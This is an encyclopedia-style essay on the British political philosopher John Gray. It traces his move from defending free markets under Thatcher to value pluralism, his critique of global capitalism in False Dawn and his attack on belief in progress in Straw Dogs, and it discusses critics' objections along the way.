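# John Gray: academic career, changes of political view and work as a critic

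## Education, first posts and the defence of free markets, 1948–1987

John Gray (born 1948) is a British political philosopher who taught at Essex, Oxford and the London School of Economics, and who has written mainly for general readers since he left university teaching in 2008. He defended free markets in the 1980s and became one of their fiercest critics in the 1990s. He then attacked the wider belief that ethics and politics improve as knowledge grows. Readers disagree about how to interpret these changes. Farrell (2008), in *Shades of Gray*, joked that so many positions must belong to several men of the same name. Gamble, in *The Last Utopia*, holds that Gray's underlying outlook stayed much the same and only his judgement of the free-market movement changed.

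### South Shields, Oxford and Essex

Gray grew up in South Shields, a port at the mouth of the Tyne in north-east England. His family was working class and loyal to Labour, and his father worked on the docks and later as a carpenter. Gray has never volunteered much more than that, and Rogers (1995) had to prod him for it in the newspaper profile *Gray Matter*. According to *John Gray*, an edition of BBC Radio 4's interview programme *Desert Island Discs*, a history teacher at his grammar school encouraged him, and he won a scholarship to read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He studied at Exeter College.

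Gray arrived at Oxford in 1968. In *The downfall of the Oxbridge don*, Gray (2026) recalls going to barely a dozen lectures in three years. The real teaching took place in weekly tutorials, where one or two students read out their essays and debated them with a tutor. Oxford philosophers of the time valued clear expression and distrusted grand abstractions, and he remembers no one telling him what to believe. He was then on the left, and in October 1968 he joined the large London demonstration against the Vietnam War, which he later judged to have had no effect on the war.

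He stayed on to write a doctorate on the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill. Corey Robin, in a 2001 magazine article that readers quoted at length beneath Farrell's post, adds that the thesis also dealt with John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) derives principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. According to Robin, Gray started out as a kind of liberal socialist and lost patience as he read. Gray called Rawls's book "almost unreadable" and "a transcendental deduction of the Labour Party in 1963", meaning that Rawls had presented one party's programme at one moment as a finding of pure reason. Robin ties this to boredom with the welfare state, which Gray came to see as a bargain among employers, unions and government at everyone else's expense. Stuart White, replying under the same post, pointed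 out that Rawls preferred a "property-owning democracy", in which capital is widely spread, and did not defend welfare-state capitalism. White is right about Rawls, though Rawls made the point most fully in later writings. Gray's weariness with the British welfare state was therefore a weak argument against Rawls.

Gray's first post was a lectureship in political theory at the University of Essex. He writes that he returned to Oxford after three years there and became a fellow of Jesus College in 1976, so he was at Essex from about 1973 to 1976. Rogers writes that he taught at "Exeter University", but this looks like a mistake, probably a confusion with his old college. Gray himself names Essex, as do the Centre for Independent Studies' *John Gray* and Times Higher Education's *'History goes on; human beings don't change very much'*.

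Essex was one of the new universities of the 1960s, and Gray found it more solidly middle class than Oxford. He says he saw a student leader there urge a crowd to ransack the campus, in the belief that this would start a workers' rising in nearby Colchester, a garrison town, and then go off to the bar. Gray told this story half a century later, long after he had abandoned left-wing politics, and he may have embellished it.

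### The turn to Hayek

By the time he settled at Jesus College, Gray was moving towards what commentators were beginning to call the New Right. This movement of the 1970s and 1980s, linked with Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Ronald Reagan in the United States, supported free markets and a smaller state. Its British members particularly opposed corporatism, the practice by which ministers, employers' bodies and trade unions settled wages and industrial policy among themselves. The movement included traditional conservatives, who cared most about authority and custom, and classical liberals, who held that law should limit government and leave people free to act, own property and trade. Classical liberalism goes back to John Locke and Adam Smith. Liberals in the current American sense usually want the state to do more than classical liberals do.

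The New Right's most admired thinker was Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist turned political philosopher, though some doctrinaire members found him insufficiently strict. In an essay that the Jack Miller Center excerpts as *The Friedrich Hayek I knew and what he got right and wrong*, Gray recalls their joke that Hayek's minimal government would supply defence, law and order, and a state opera.

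Steven Lukes, a man of the left who supervised Gray's research, suggested that he read Hayek. "I take responsibility for directing him to Hayek, but not for anything else," Lukes told Rogers. Sources differ slightly on the dates. Rogers places the conversion in the late 1970s and calls it rapid. Gray wrote in the New Statesman in 2015 that his interest in Hayek began in the early 1970s and had as much to do with the Vienna of Hayek's youth as with British politics. When they met, around the end of that decade, one of Gray's first questions was whether Hayek had known the satirist Karl Kraus. Robert Colls's article "Ethics Man" dates Gray's move to the right to 1976. Gray had voted Labour into the middle of the decade, and had come to think that new technology, a changed financial system and rising economic powers were remaking the world while the left failed to notice. These accounts are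 broadly consistent if Gray read Hayek some years before he became a supporter. They also mean that he changed sides before Thatcher took office in 1979. A reviewer for the Mises Institute, an American libertarian body, met him that year and found "a forceful and erudite advocate of classical liberalism".

### Mill on Liberty

Gray's first book, *Mill on Liberty: A Defence* (1983), grew out of the thesis and deals with an apparent conflict in Mill's thought. Mill was a utilitarian: he held that happiness is the only thing good in itself, and that we should judge conduct and institutions by how much of it they produce. In *On Liberty* (1859) he also argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. If banning some harmless practice would please the majority more than it hurt the few, utilitarianism would apparently justify a ban that the principle in *On Liberty*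 forbids. Critics since the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen have concluded that Mill could not consistently hold both views.

Gray argued that Mill could be a utilitarian and still defend a firm rule protecting freedom, because the principle of utility is a standard for ranking outcomes, not a goal that people must aim at. There are good reasons not to aim at happiness directly. Mill had learned from a breakdown in his youth that people are more likely to find happiness while pursuing something else than by making it their goal. The same holds for a society. Officials who weigh the happiness at stake in each case will often misjudge it and will lean towards restricting whatever the majority dislikes, and nobody can plan a life around a freedom that the next calculation may remove. A utilitarian who sees this will want a firm rule that takes such calculations out of officials' hands.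 This position is called indirect utilitarianism.

That explains why there should be some firm rule. To explain why the rule should protect liberty, Gray turned to Mill's account of happiness. On this view, people differ and find out what suits them largely by trying things, and much of their happiness lies in actively pursuing projects they have chosen. Everyone therefore has a vital interest in autonomy, and in the security without which autonomy is worth little. "Harm" in Mill's rule then means damage to vital interests, so being shocked or annoyed does not count. Society may consider interfering only when an act threatens such harm, and even then interference is not always justified, because it may do more harm than good.

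The rule applies to one of Mill's own examples, an imagined country whose Muslim majority bans everyone from eating pork. The majority's disgust is sincere, and if it counted, it might well outweigh the minority's pleasure in a meal. But on Gray's reading, a utilitarian legislator may not start to weigh costs and benefits, because eating pork damages no one else's vital interests.

This defence makes the strictness of the rule depend on two factual claims, that officials are poor judges and that people are happier when they choose for themselves. If a government knew that one exception would leave people happier overall, with no knock-on effects, a utilitarian would struggle to say why it should keep the rule. Gray's Mill can answer that no government can know this, and that a government which makes an exception whenever it feels sure will make many bad ones. This is a strong point about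 real governments. The claim about happiness is weaker, since plenty of people in traditional societies seem content with lives they never chose. Gray later gave up the defence. In Conversations with Tyler's *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism* (2023) he remarked in passing that Mill had tried to be a consistent utilitarian "but never was".

### Hayek on Liberty

*Hayek on Liberty* (1984) centres on the ignorance of officials, which is one premise among several in the book on Mill. Hayek's case against central planning is that even devoted and clever planners cannot gather the knowledge they would need, because it is scattered in small pieces among millions of people. Much of it concerns passing local facts, such as which machine is idle this week or which supplier is reliable. Gray particularly stressed that a good deal of this knowledge is unspoken. A foreman may know how far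 he can push a furnace without being able to write it down, so faster reporting to the centre would not give planners that knowledge.

Markets use this knowledge without collecting it. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek gives the example of a tin shortage. A source of supply may have failed, or someone may have found a profitable new use for the metal. Hayek thought it significant that the users of tin need not know which. Buyers compete for the remaining tin, and its price rises. A canning firm that knows nothing about the cause might put a thinner coating on its cans or switch to glass jars, while a solder maker with no good substitute might pay the higher price and carry on. If the canner switches to glass, the price of glass rises too, and other users of glass begin to economise. Tin thus goes from those who can most easily do without it to those who cannot, without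 anyone surveying the whole market.

A planner trying to get the same result by decree would have to know how much tin each user could save, what they would lose by saving it and what they would use instead, and then find out the same about every replacement. Many of the answers would be out of date by the time the planner received them.

Skidelsky (1996), in *After serfdom*, a review of Gamble's book on Hayek, reports that Gamble, once a Marxist supporter of planning, came to accept the argument as decisive against every kind of central planning, but not against some decentralised forms of socialism. That seems right, since firms owned by their workers could respond to the price of tin just as the canner does. The argument also does not show that markets, left alone, will run an economy well, even though planners may lack the knowledge to do so. Gray later pressed this objection himself.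 In *The role of the sceptic*, a conversation published by Eurozine, he denied that a market left to itself even tends towards perfect coordination.

Gray's 1984 book on Hayek credited him with more than the defeat of planning. Its first chapters, as Routledge lists them, move from the origins of Hayek's system to "spontaneous social order", meaning order that arises from people's separate actions without design, and then to law. A blog post on Hayek, *Gray's Anatomy* (2009), quotes a passage near the start of the book in which Gray finds in Hayek a classical liberalism "purified of errors". The two errors he names are abstract individualism, which treats people as though they came into the world fully formed and owed nothing to any society, and uncritical rationalism, which puts too much faith in reason as a guide to how people should live together. Gray thought Hayek had corrected both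 by learning from conservative philosophy. On this view, if much of our knowledge is unspoken, some of it will be stored in customs that nobody can fully justify. This was a defence of the free market for people who respected tradition, and it had an obvious audience in Britain in 1984.

In an endorsement quoted by Gamble, Hayek called the book the first survey to show a full understanding of his work and to take his ideas "beyond the point at which I left off". His praise is good evidence that the book presents his ideas faithfully, though it doesn't establish whether they are true.

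*Liberalism*, a short general account of the tradition, followed in 1986. Gray found four strands in it: liberals put the individual before the group, give each person the same moral worth, think that institutions can be improved, and regard the human species as morally one. He later turned against the last two. He praised classical liberalism as "the political theory of modernity", a phrase quoted in Prospect's review of one of his later books. He meant that it belonged to a particular history, in which early modern Europeans increasingly wanted to decide for themselves how to live and liberalism was the answer to the problem of keeping order among them. He also thought at this stage that personal freedom and settled moral traditions supported each other as long as government did not interfere, because moving power to the state took practical knowledge away from the people who had it.

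The book reaches no firm conclusion on whether liberalism could claim authority over societies without that history, a question Gray called "the search for foundations". This is notable for a supposed ideologue writing in the middle of the Thatcher years.

### Think tanks, and how Thatcherite he was

Gray also worked with organisations outside the university. In Britain he wrote papers for the Institute of Economic Affairs, which had argued for free markets since the 1950s, and for the Centre for Policy Studies, which Thatcher had helped to found. In the United States he worked with two libertarian foundations, the Cato Institute and the Liberty Fund. In *A contrary ventriloquist*, Walker (1995) adds the *Salisbury Review*, a journal of traditionalist conservatism, and reports that some Oxford colleagues later thought Gray a chameleon, blue in the 1980s and pink in the 1990s. Rogers found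 that there were nastier suggestions at the time that someone had "bought" him.

Gray denies that he was ever a true believer. He told Derbyshire (2009), in *Profile*, that he had seen early Thatcherite policy only as a response to "local difficulties", and in 2026 he wrote that the market had been useful for shaking up the stagnant corporatism of the 1970s but was "not an all-purpose panacea". Others recall more enthusiasm. According to Times Higher Education, people saw him in the early 1980s as a passionate free marketeer, and he helped to shape Thatcherite doctrine. Richard Reeves, a biographer of Mill who knows Gray well, told Derbyshire that Gray had been an "enthusiast for Thatcherism" because he was an enthusiast for change and liked the side of Thatcher that wanted to break things open. David Willetts, a student of Gray's at Oxford who became a Conservative politician, remembered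 him as "never really in with or interested in the Conservative Establishment".

Reeves's and Willetts's accounts are compatible, since Gray could be keen on the government's radicalism and bored by its party. His denial is harder to reconcile with his own books, which offered a classical liberalism purified of its errors as a general theory, not just a remedy for local difficulties. In 1995, much nearer to the events, he told Rogers, "In retrospect, I stayed in too long", which suggests that he had once belonged. But his denial has some support. He hesitated over foundations in *Liberalism*, and even in 1995, when he had turned against the Conservatives and was not trying to please the right, he still called Thatcherism a compelling response to dilemmas that had looked insoluble. That is close to the "local difficulties" view. Most likely, he believed in Hayek for some years and in Thatcher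 rather less.

Gray was close enough to Margaret Thatcher to argue with her. By his account, he was alone with her after a meeting in 1987 and raised her plan to abolish academic tenure, which made it hard to dismiss university teachers. He told her that she had only a few dozen academic supporters, that most of them opposed the measure, and that tenure might be worth keeping because it protected such minorities. She glared at him. When he asked whether alienating academics would increase opposition to her policies, she replied, "We'll win without you." Parliament abolished tenure the following year.

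## The break with the New Right, 1987–2000

By one of his own accounts, Gray was already leaving the New Right when he argued with Thatcher about tenure. "The moment I really jumped ship was the moment of triumph – 1987 onwards," he told Derbyshire in 2009. In his view, Thatcherism had become "a kind of theory" and had begun to resemble Marxism-Leninism. Thatcherites and Leninists both expected radical progress and thought culture and custom mattered less than economic arrangements.

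Gray described a slower process to Swain (2000), in *First right, second left*. One cause was the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax on adults, which he said he had opposed from the start because people would see it as an attack on liberty. He also disliked the New Right's "indifference, bordering on contempt" for those who lost out from economic change. His main objection was that "a ragbag of local solutions to British problems" had hardened into a programme for the whole world. He thought privatisation could work in Britain, where the government owned less than a fifth of industry, but did not think it would transfer to the Soviet bloc, where the state had owned more than nine-tenths of industry and farming for years.

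Gray also had a conservative worry about free markets. They reward people who move for work, and they close uncompetitive firms even when a town depends on them. This can weaken the settled families and neighbourhoods that conservatives value, where people learn the habits of trust that capitalism needs. Willetts told Derbyshire that Gray increasingly feared free-market conservatism would destroy itself by eroding these traditions.

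Two further reasons were more personal. Gray told Walker that years of conversation with Raymond Plant, a Labour political theorist, had convinced him that there was such a thing as social justice. Hayek had denied this, arguing that only deliberate acts can be unjust and that nobody intends the distribution of income a market produces. Plant replied in print that governments can foresee who will do badly out of markets, and are responsible for what they foresee and could prevent. Gray also told Rogers that a close relative's serious illness had made him appreciate the importance of the National Health Service.

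These two reasons probably belong to a later stage than 1987. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed *Beyond the New Right* (1993) in the London Review of Books that November and found Gray still attacking the idea of social justice and still wanting the NHS to wither away. Some of these opinions may have been old, since Gray had written the essays over five years, but he chose to reprint them. His doubts about doctrine seem to have come first. Alan Ryan wrote in the New York Review of Books in 2001 that Gray had decided before Thatcher fell in autumn 1990 that she was a menace to intellectual life and to the British sense of community. Gray's 1995 admission that he had stayed in too long therefore fits the evidence better than "jumped ship", which makes the break sound cleaner than it was.

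### Beyond the New Right

*Beyond the New Right* shows Gray's views changing, since he sometimes rejects in a later chapter what he accepted in an earlier one. His argument about the environment starts with pollution in the Soviet Union and at first makes an ordinary case for private property. Nobody has much reason to stop overgrazing a pasture that nobody owns, whereas a farmer who owns the land bears the loss if it is ruined. But factory smoke falls on other people's forests, and no one can own the wind, so Gray accepts that some problems need regulation.

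Gray extended the point from the natural environment to the social one. He argued that markets depend on courts and police, and also on families, churches, universities and safe public places, which markets may not supply. He did not want privatisation "if Detroit is at the end of it". He therefore thought government had to look after the common environment and provide decently for the poor.

Waldron pointed out that planning a city or a transport system takes the kind of scattered knowledge that Hayek said planners lack, and that officials do not acquire it just because the market has failed. Gray did not answer this. He could have said that clumsy public provision is sometimes better than none, but he would then have had to judge government case by case and rely much less on Hayek than before.

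The book also shows him losing faith in personal autonomy, the value at the centre of his work on Mill. In the earlier essays he defended markets because they let people run their own lives, but in the later ones he wondered whether a good life depends more on "embeddedness in communities".

### Isaiah Berlin and value pluralism

Gray found a philosophical basis for these doubts in the work of Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, about whom he published a book in 1995. From Berlin he took value pluralism, the view that real goods conflict and that no single scale can rank them all. Bacon (2010), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, shows that Gray saw such conflicts between liberty and equality, between different kinds of liberty, and between whole ways of life that prize incompatible virtues. Ryan's example is the military hero and the ascetic monk. Both have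 genuine virtues, but no one can fully practise both sets, so whoever chooses one life gives up something of value in the other. Value pluralism differs from relativism, which would hold that each life is good only in the opinion of those who admire it.

Gray later used racist speech as an example. If a government permits a rally at which a speaker plans to abuse an ethnic minority, members of that minority may have to live with fear and hatred. If it bans the rally, it silences a political opinion, and Gray insisted that this is a real loss of freedom, whatever lawyers call it. A utilitarian would weigh the fear against the silencing by measuring both in happiness, but a pluralist denies that such a common measure exists. Most European countries restrict racist speech, partly because of the Holocaust, while American judges regularly strike down restrictions. In Gray's view, both sides can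 have good reasons rooted in their own histories, and neither need be mistaken.

Berlin thought that pluralism supported liberalism. If no way of life is best for everyone, people need an area free from interference in which to choose among them. Gray replied that this puts freedom from interference above other goods, which is the kind of general ranking that pluralism rules out. Appealing to rights does not avoid the problem, because deciding what a right protects means judging which human interests matter most, and people who rank goods differently will disagree about that. A government that restricts some freedom for the sake of peace or a shared religious life may therefore be choosing one real good over another. Gray concluded that liberal government is one legitimate form among several and has no universal authority.

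He called what remained of Berlin's position "agonistic liberalism", from the Greek word for a contest. Agonistic liberals accept lasting conflict between values and support liberal institutions without claiming that reason requires everyone to have them. It is unclear how much of this Berlin himself believed. Ryan says that Berlin was surprised to be cast as "the Nietzsche of All Souls", and Reason's *What's the Big Idea?* (1996) suggested that the book might reveal more about Gray than about Berlin.

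Gray now applied the argument to his own earlier work. In the 1996 edition of *Mill on Liberty*, he kept his interpretation of Mill but added a long postscript against Mill's liberalism, which he thought presented a European ideal of individuality as a universal human one. Four years later he gave up much of the interpretation too. In *Mill's liberalism and liberalism's posterity*, Gray (2000) called Mill's theory a form of perfectionism, which judges actions and institutions by an ideal of human life, and denied that it was any kind of utilitarianism. In a new chapter for a later edition of *Hayek on Liberty*, he argued that Hayek's liberalism was flawed. According to Ryan, Gray now thought Mill a much better guide than Hayek to how a liberal should behave.

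### Enlightenment's Wake

In *Enlightenment's Wake* (1995), Gray traced Marxism, American liberalism and now the free-market right to the "Enlightenment project", the attempt to replace customary ways of life with one rational morality and one universal civilisation. He called the free-market right's programme "a Maoism of the Right". He had once hoped that a more traditional conservatism could resist the Enlightenment project, but by 1995 he thought that the market reforms had destroyed too many of the institutions that such conservatives wanted to keep. Rogers reports him quoting Wittgenstein's remark that repairing a damaged tradition is like mending a spider's web with bare hands.

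Gray recommended the "social market", in which each society adapts markets to its own customs and needs rather than following a single model. He admired some East Asian governments for refusing to tolerate mass unemployment, and thought Western countries could learn from this.

The philosopher Brian Barry considered this picture of the Enlightenment a crude caricature, and Ryan pointed out that Montesquieu, Diderot, Voltaire and Rousseau did not want one worldwide civilisation. According to Bacon, Gray argued in his defence that Enlightenment thinkers differed but that enough of them shared this aim for it to count as a project. That is a fair reply to anyone who says no such ambition existed, but it gives much less support to Gray's habit of tracing so many modern failures to that ambition.

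### Can a pluralist have a universal standard?

Gray had denied that every state must be liberal, but he did not think that every state was legitimate. In the journal International Affairs he wrote that a state's legitimacy depends on how well it protects its citizens from "the worst evils", such as war, violent crime and destitution. Prospect asked in 1998 what sort of claim this was. If Gray meant that every government ought to provide this protection, he was relying on a universal principle of the kind he had mocked. If he meant only that people tend to overthrow governments that fail to provide it, he had no grounds for calling one regime better than another.

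He gave his fullest answer in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that some liberals have seen toleration as a route to agreement on the best way of life, and others as terms of peace between people who will never agree. Gray took the second view, which he traced to Thomas Hobbes, and called its aim modus vivendi, meaning peaceful coexistence between ways of life that do not share an idea of the good. The terms vary from place to place. Singapore allows people to practise their religions but forbids them to seek converts, and Gray thought this had helped it to avoid religious strife. The Ottoman Empire let recognised religious communities govern their own members, but gave them no right to leave the community they were born into.

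Gray explicitly set a universal minimum standard for these arrangements. He held that no legitimate regime may practise genocide or torture, persecute a religion, suppress minorities or leave basic needs unmet. He based this standard on the experience of suffering such things, which he argued is much the same for anyone, whatever they believe.

This answers the charge of simple contradiction. Many kinds of government could avoid torture and persecution, so a universal minimum need not make liberal democracy compulsory. But Gray now had to explain why the minimum includes freedom from torture but not freedom of speech. In *How do you like your liberalism*, Newey (2001) expected liberals to reply that free expression, free worship and the vote are basic goods too. In *Pluralism After Liberalism*, Mehta (1997) had already argued that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will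 look more liberal than Gray supposed. One practical reason to agree is that people who cannot criticise their rulers will find it hard to expose torture, let alone stop it.

Singapore shows how unclear the minimum can be. Bacon observes that preaching is central to some believers' faith, so they could regard a ban on seeking converts as discrimination. Gray thought the ban was a reasonable restriction to accept for the sake of peace. To settle the matter, someone has to decide what counts as persecution, and Gray's own pluralism implies that people with different ways of life may disagree about that.

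It is also unclear why peace should come first. In *Hayek swapped for Swampy* (1997), a Times Higher Education review of an earlier collection of Gray's essays, Newey asked why a pluralist should give coexistence more weight than a fanatic's creed. Hobbes could answer that people need peace for almost anything else they want. That is a good reason for most people, but it rests on facts about human needs and does not require anyone to be a pluralist. Gray would not separate the case for peace from pluralism. Yet as Bacon says, a devout believer who accepted that many incompatible ways of life are equally good would have changed his faith considerably, and Gray had criticised Enlightenment liberals for demanding that kind of change.

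George Crowder, an Australian political theorist, accepted value pluralism but thought that Gray had drawn the wrong political lesson from it. In *Gray and the Politics of Pluralism* (2006), Crowder found three successive positions in Gray's work. Gray first treated choices between conflicting goods as beyond reason, then allowed that people could reason about them within a tradition, and finally relied on modus vivendi to settle conflicts between traditions. Crowder rejected all three positions and wanted to restore Berlin's link between pluralism and a universal liberalism, with better arguments than Berlin had given. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, he held that pluralists should be ready to question traditions and that pluralism supports personal autonomy. This is plausible because goods conflict within traditions as well as between them, so custom will not settle every choice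 and people need some independence of mind to choose well.

Gray can reply that a settled life with little choice may also be good, and that Crowder has again ranked autonomy above other values. This reply works against the claim that everyone must live autonomously, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that people should be free to leave a way of life that no longer suits them. Crowder's criticism therefore weakens Gray's defence of authoritarian but peaceful regimes more than it weakens his point that liberal societies may differ among themselves.

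### False Dawn

Gray had argued against a universal civilisation mostly as a philosopher. In *False Dawn: The Delusions of Global Capitalism* (1998), he applied this argument to the world economy for a general audience. His main target was neoliberalism, by which he meant the policy of extending deregulated free markets across society and the world.

Gray started from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), which describes how the free market was created in nineteenth-century England. Markets of some kind exist almost everywhere, but customs and laws usually limit them. Polanyi argued that only a strong state can remove those limits, and that people then press for protection from the results. As Gamble puts it, laissez-faire has to be centrally planned. Gray thought that the British experiment of the 1840s had lasted only about three decades, and that the United States and bodies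 such as the International Monetary Fund were now repeating it across the world, with no world government to regulate the outcome.

He also expected bad forms of capitalism to drive out good ones. A firm that has to help pay for generous welfare and secure jobs can be undercut by a competitor in a country without them. Governments then feel pressure to cut welfare and job security, and the resulting insecurity helps nationalists. Gray wanted to reform the world economy so that it would accept, in the words of *False Dawn*, "a diversity of cultures, regimes and market economies as a permanent reality".

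Economists strongly criticised the book. Skidelsky (1998), in *What's wrong with global capitalism?*, accused Gray of blaming free-market reforms for the crises that had made reform necessary. New Zealand was stagnant and deep in debt before its reforms, and Mexico's heavily regulated economy had become unsustainable by 1982. He also pointed out that Gray described American productivity as steadily rising just after attributing job growth to how little productivity had risen. Meghnad Desai, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), called it "a bad book by a good author" in *Doom's silverish lining* (Times Higher Education, 1998). He noted that Mexico lost six years to stagnation in the debt crisis of the early 1980s, but only one year of growth in the crisis of 1994, when capital moved more freely. Desai also asked why anyone should fear a global free market if it could be neither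 created nor sustained. This objection was weaker than the factual ones, because Gray had an answer to it: communism never achieved its aims either, and the attempt caused immense suffering.

Gamble records that the book had a mixed reception. Some reviewers welcomed its attack on neoliberalism but found the book too pessimistic or doubted its account of the Enlightenment. Gray exaggerated when he later told Times Higher Education that everyone attacked it until Russia defaulted on its debts in August 1998.

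*False Dawn*'s reputation rose after the financial crisis of 2008. Gray had written that "overshoot" was the normal condition of financial markets and had warned of an "enormous, practically unknowable virtual economy of financial derivatives", contracts whose value depends on that of other assets. He described one part of the danger well. In 2008 banks had large holdings linked to risky American mortgages, and when borrowers stopped paying, lenders could not tell which banks were safe.

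He was less accurate about timing and consequences. FEE's *False Dawn* (2000) quotes his "pretty safe bet" that within a few years hardly anyone would admit to having supported the global regime. The crash came ten years after the book, and most of those years were boom years. He had also warned that without radical reform the world risked repeating the trade wars and competitive devaluations of the 1930s, but in 2008 and 2009 governments rescued the banks and kept most trade open. The American tariffs that began in 2018 fit the warning better, but they came twenty years after the book. The crisis in Asia's fast-growing "tiger" economies began in July 1997, eight months before the book came out, so Gray deserves little credit for predicting their collapse, although Swain says he did. Gray saw that the financial system was fragile when many economists were complacent about it, but he did not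 forecast the crash of 2008 in any detail.

### New Labour and the move to London

By October 1995 Gray had put his hopes in Tony Blair, who led the Labour Party as New Labour and became prime minister in 1997. That November Gray argued in Prospect for an ideal of equality based on inclusion and on meeting basic needs. When *False Dawn* appeared, he was supporting a government that had accepted global markets. Thatcher asked Skidelsky, "What ever happened to John Gray? He used to be one of us."

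Some colleagues suspected Gray of following power, as they had in the 1980s. Ryan answered that an opportunist would hardly have attacked globalisation so fiercely while courting Blair, who was enthusiastic about it. That is a fair point, but Gray's position was still inconsistent. He had written in *False Dawn* that global markets made social democracy unviable, so it is hard to see what he expected a Labour government to achieve.

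Walker and Rogers still described Gray as a fellow and a lecturer in 1995. He became professor of politics at Oxford soon afterwards, probably in 1996, when the university gave 162 of its academics the title of professor without changing their pay or duties. He then left Jesus College after some 22 years to become professor of European thought at the LSE. Rees-Mogg (1998) was already using that title for him in *The uncaring market* in March 1998.

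In 2009 Gray recalled that he had begun to criticise Blair "quite quickly", once Blair moved closer to Thatcher's policies. But in January 2000, nearly three years into Blair's government, Swain reported that Gray's support for New Labour was "difficult to shake", and he praised ministers for being open-minded and having no ideology.

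## The case against progress and the end of the LSE years, 2000–2008

Gray had attacked the global free market in *False Dawn*. In the books he wrote at the LSE after 2000, he extended that attack to the belief in progress, asking why anyone thought history was heading anywhere. Derbyshire treats all the books that followed as elaborations of one theme, with neoliberalism as only the latest in a series of impossible utopias.

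Gray later gave a personal reason for his doubts in an interview with Sullivan (2023), published as *Transcript*. He recalled the street community in South Shields where he grew up, with its outside toilets, tin baths and unlocked front doors. The authorities demolished the streets and moved the families to estates with central heating and proper bathrooms. Within a year or two, he said, there was graffiti and street crime. He concluded that great advances often bring losses, though it took him a long time to fully realise how much this experience had shaped him. The story supports the claim that a gain in one respect may bring a loss in another, but it doesn't show that the gains themselves disappear, since the new homes presumably still had heating and bathrooms.

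### Straw Dogs

*Straw Dogs: Thoughts on Humans and Other Animals* (2002) consists of short fragments, and readers have to piece the argument together. Campbell (2002) notes that Gray invites readers to dip in at random, because he keeps returning to the same few themes. Gray did not mean the book as academic philosophy. Its title comes from the *Tao Te Ching*, in which heaven and earth treat living things like the straw dogs that people used in rituals and then threw away. The novelists J. G. Ballard and Will Self praised the book extravagantly.

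Gray uses "humanism" to mean the belief that humans differ in kind from other animals and can direct their own history. His attack on it starts from Darwin. Because humans evolved as other animals did, he sees no reason to expect a special future for them. In a line listed in Goodreads' *Straw Dogs Quotes*, he points out that nobody speaks of a time when whales or gorillas will be masters of their destinies, and asks why people say it of humans. Darwin's evidence establishes the shared ancestry, but to reach his conclusion Gray would also have to show that the human abilities to write things down, make laws and argue about where they are going make no lasting difference. The American critic Danny Postel, reviewing the book in The Nation in December 2003, also objected that humanists had welcomed Darwin from the beginning and that Gray named none who had not.

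Gray also drew a bolder conclusion from Darwin, in a passage that the British sociologist Laurie Taylor read out at a public event and later quoted in New Humanist. Gray argued that evolution shaped the human mind for survival, not truth, so humans cannot hope to know the truth through science and become free. Yet in *John Gray in Conversation with Nick Hackworth*, he called scientific progress "just a fact", confirmed by humans' growing power over the world. If minds that evolved for survival can work out astronomy and genetics, their origin cannot be what stops them from learning how to live together.

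He therefore turns to history for another reason to treat ethics differently. In a foreword to *Straw Dogs*, he writes that scientific knowledge is cumulative, whereas in the rest of human life one generation may lose what another gained. Science, he argues, makes people more powerful but not wiser. Pogroms are as old as Christendom, but the Holocaust also required railways, the telegraph and poison gas. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that knowledge makes people kind. It does not show that ethical gains cannot last, because people can also use railways and telegraphs to bring food to a famine.

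Gray explained the difference between science and politics better in his conversation with Sullivan. If a plague killed nine-tenths of the world's scientists, Gray thinks the survivors would rebuild science fairly quickly from libraries and electronic records. If every liberal society disappeared, liberalism might never return, because it consists mainly of practices that people learn from one another. A defeated government does not learn to hand over power from a written constitution. So political gains are probably more fragile than scientific ones, but their loss is not inevitable, because habits can also survive for centuries.

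Gray calls the belief he attacks meliorism. Many people use that word for the view that human effort can make the world better, but he told Derbyshire that he means the stronger belief that moral and political improvements can be made as permanent as scientific discoveries. Much of the quarrel over *Straw Dogs* comes from this difference, because his critics were usually defending the weaker belief.

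Gray thinks people hold the stronger belief because they inherited it from Christianity. The Greeks and many others saw history as a cycle, but Christians saw it as a story that ends in salvation. When educated Europeans lost their faith, they kept the story but expected salvation to come from human knowledge instead of God. In his 2004 essay *An illusion with a future*, Gray called progress a faith and denied that it came from empirical inquiry. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Opium of Progress*, he also wrote there that none of the world's religions contains the idea. That is compatible with a Christian origin only if secular thinkers changed the Christian hope a good deal, and in that case Christianity explains less than Gray suggests.

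Malcolm Bull pressed this point in the London Review of Books when he reviewed Gray's later book *Black Mass*. The German philosopher Karl Löwith had argued in 1949 that belief in progress was Christian hope in secular form. Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied that Christians expected God to intervene in history from outside, whereas believers in progress extrapolate from what people have already achieved. Blumenberg suggested that the idea of progress might come from astronomy, which depends on observations made centuries apart. Gray ignored this debate. Bull's more serious objection was that an idea can have a religious origin and still be sound, as political theorists still use the concept of sovereignty, which also has religious precursors.

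Gray finally argues that human control of history is an illusion. He describes technology as "an event that has befallen the world", and he denies that humanity can act, since there are only many people with conflicting purposes. Nobody decided on behalf of the species to invent the wheel or the internet, but Gray asserts the general claim without proving it. Governments worked together to eradicate smallpox, which last spread naturally in 1977. Gray could answer that the biologists who understand diseases can also make weapons of them, but that would show that human control is partial and dangerous, not that it is an illusion.

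Gray's practical advice was mild. He told Hackworth that people could drop the burden of false hopes, live their lives and be kind. Anyone who needed a myth, he said, would be safer with an old religion than with a political one.

### Straw men, passivity and changes of mind

Terry Eagleton, a Marxist literary critic, wrote in the Guardian in September 2002 that Gray scoffed at progress for 150 pages and then conceded that there was something to be said for anaesthetics. The concession was not inconsistent, because Gray had never denied technical progress, but it does weaken his wider case against progress. Patients get anaesthetics because doctors train one another, hospitals pay for the drugs and the public now expects surgery to be painless. People have maintained and extended these arrangements since the 1840s, and they are a lasting improvement in how humans treat each other as well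 as in chemistry.

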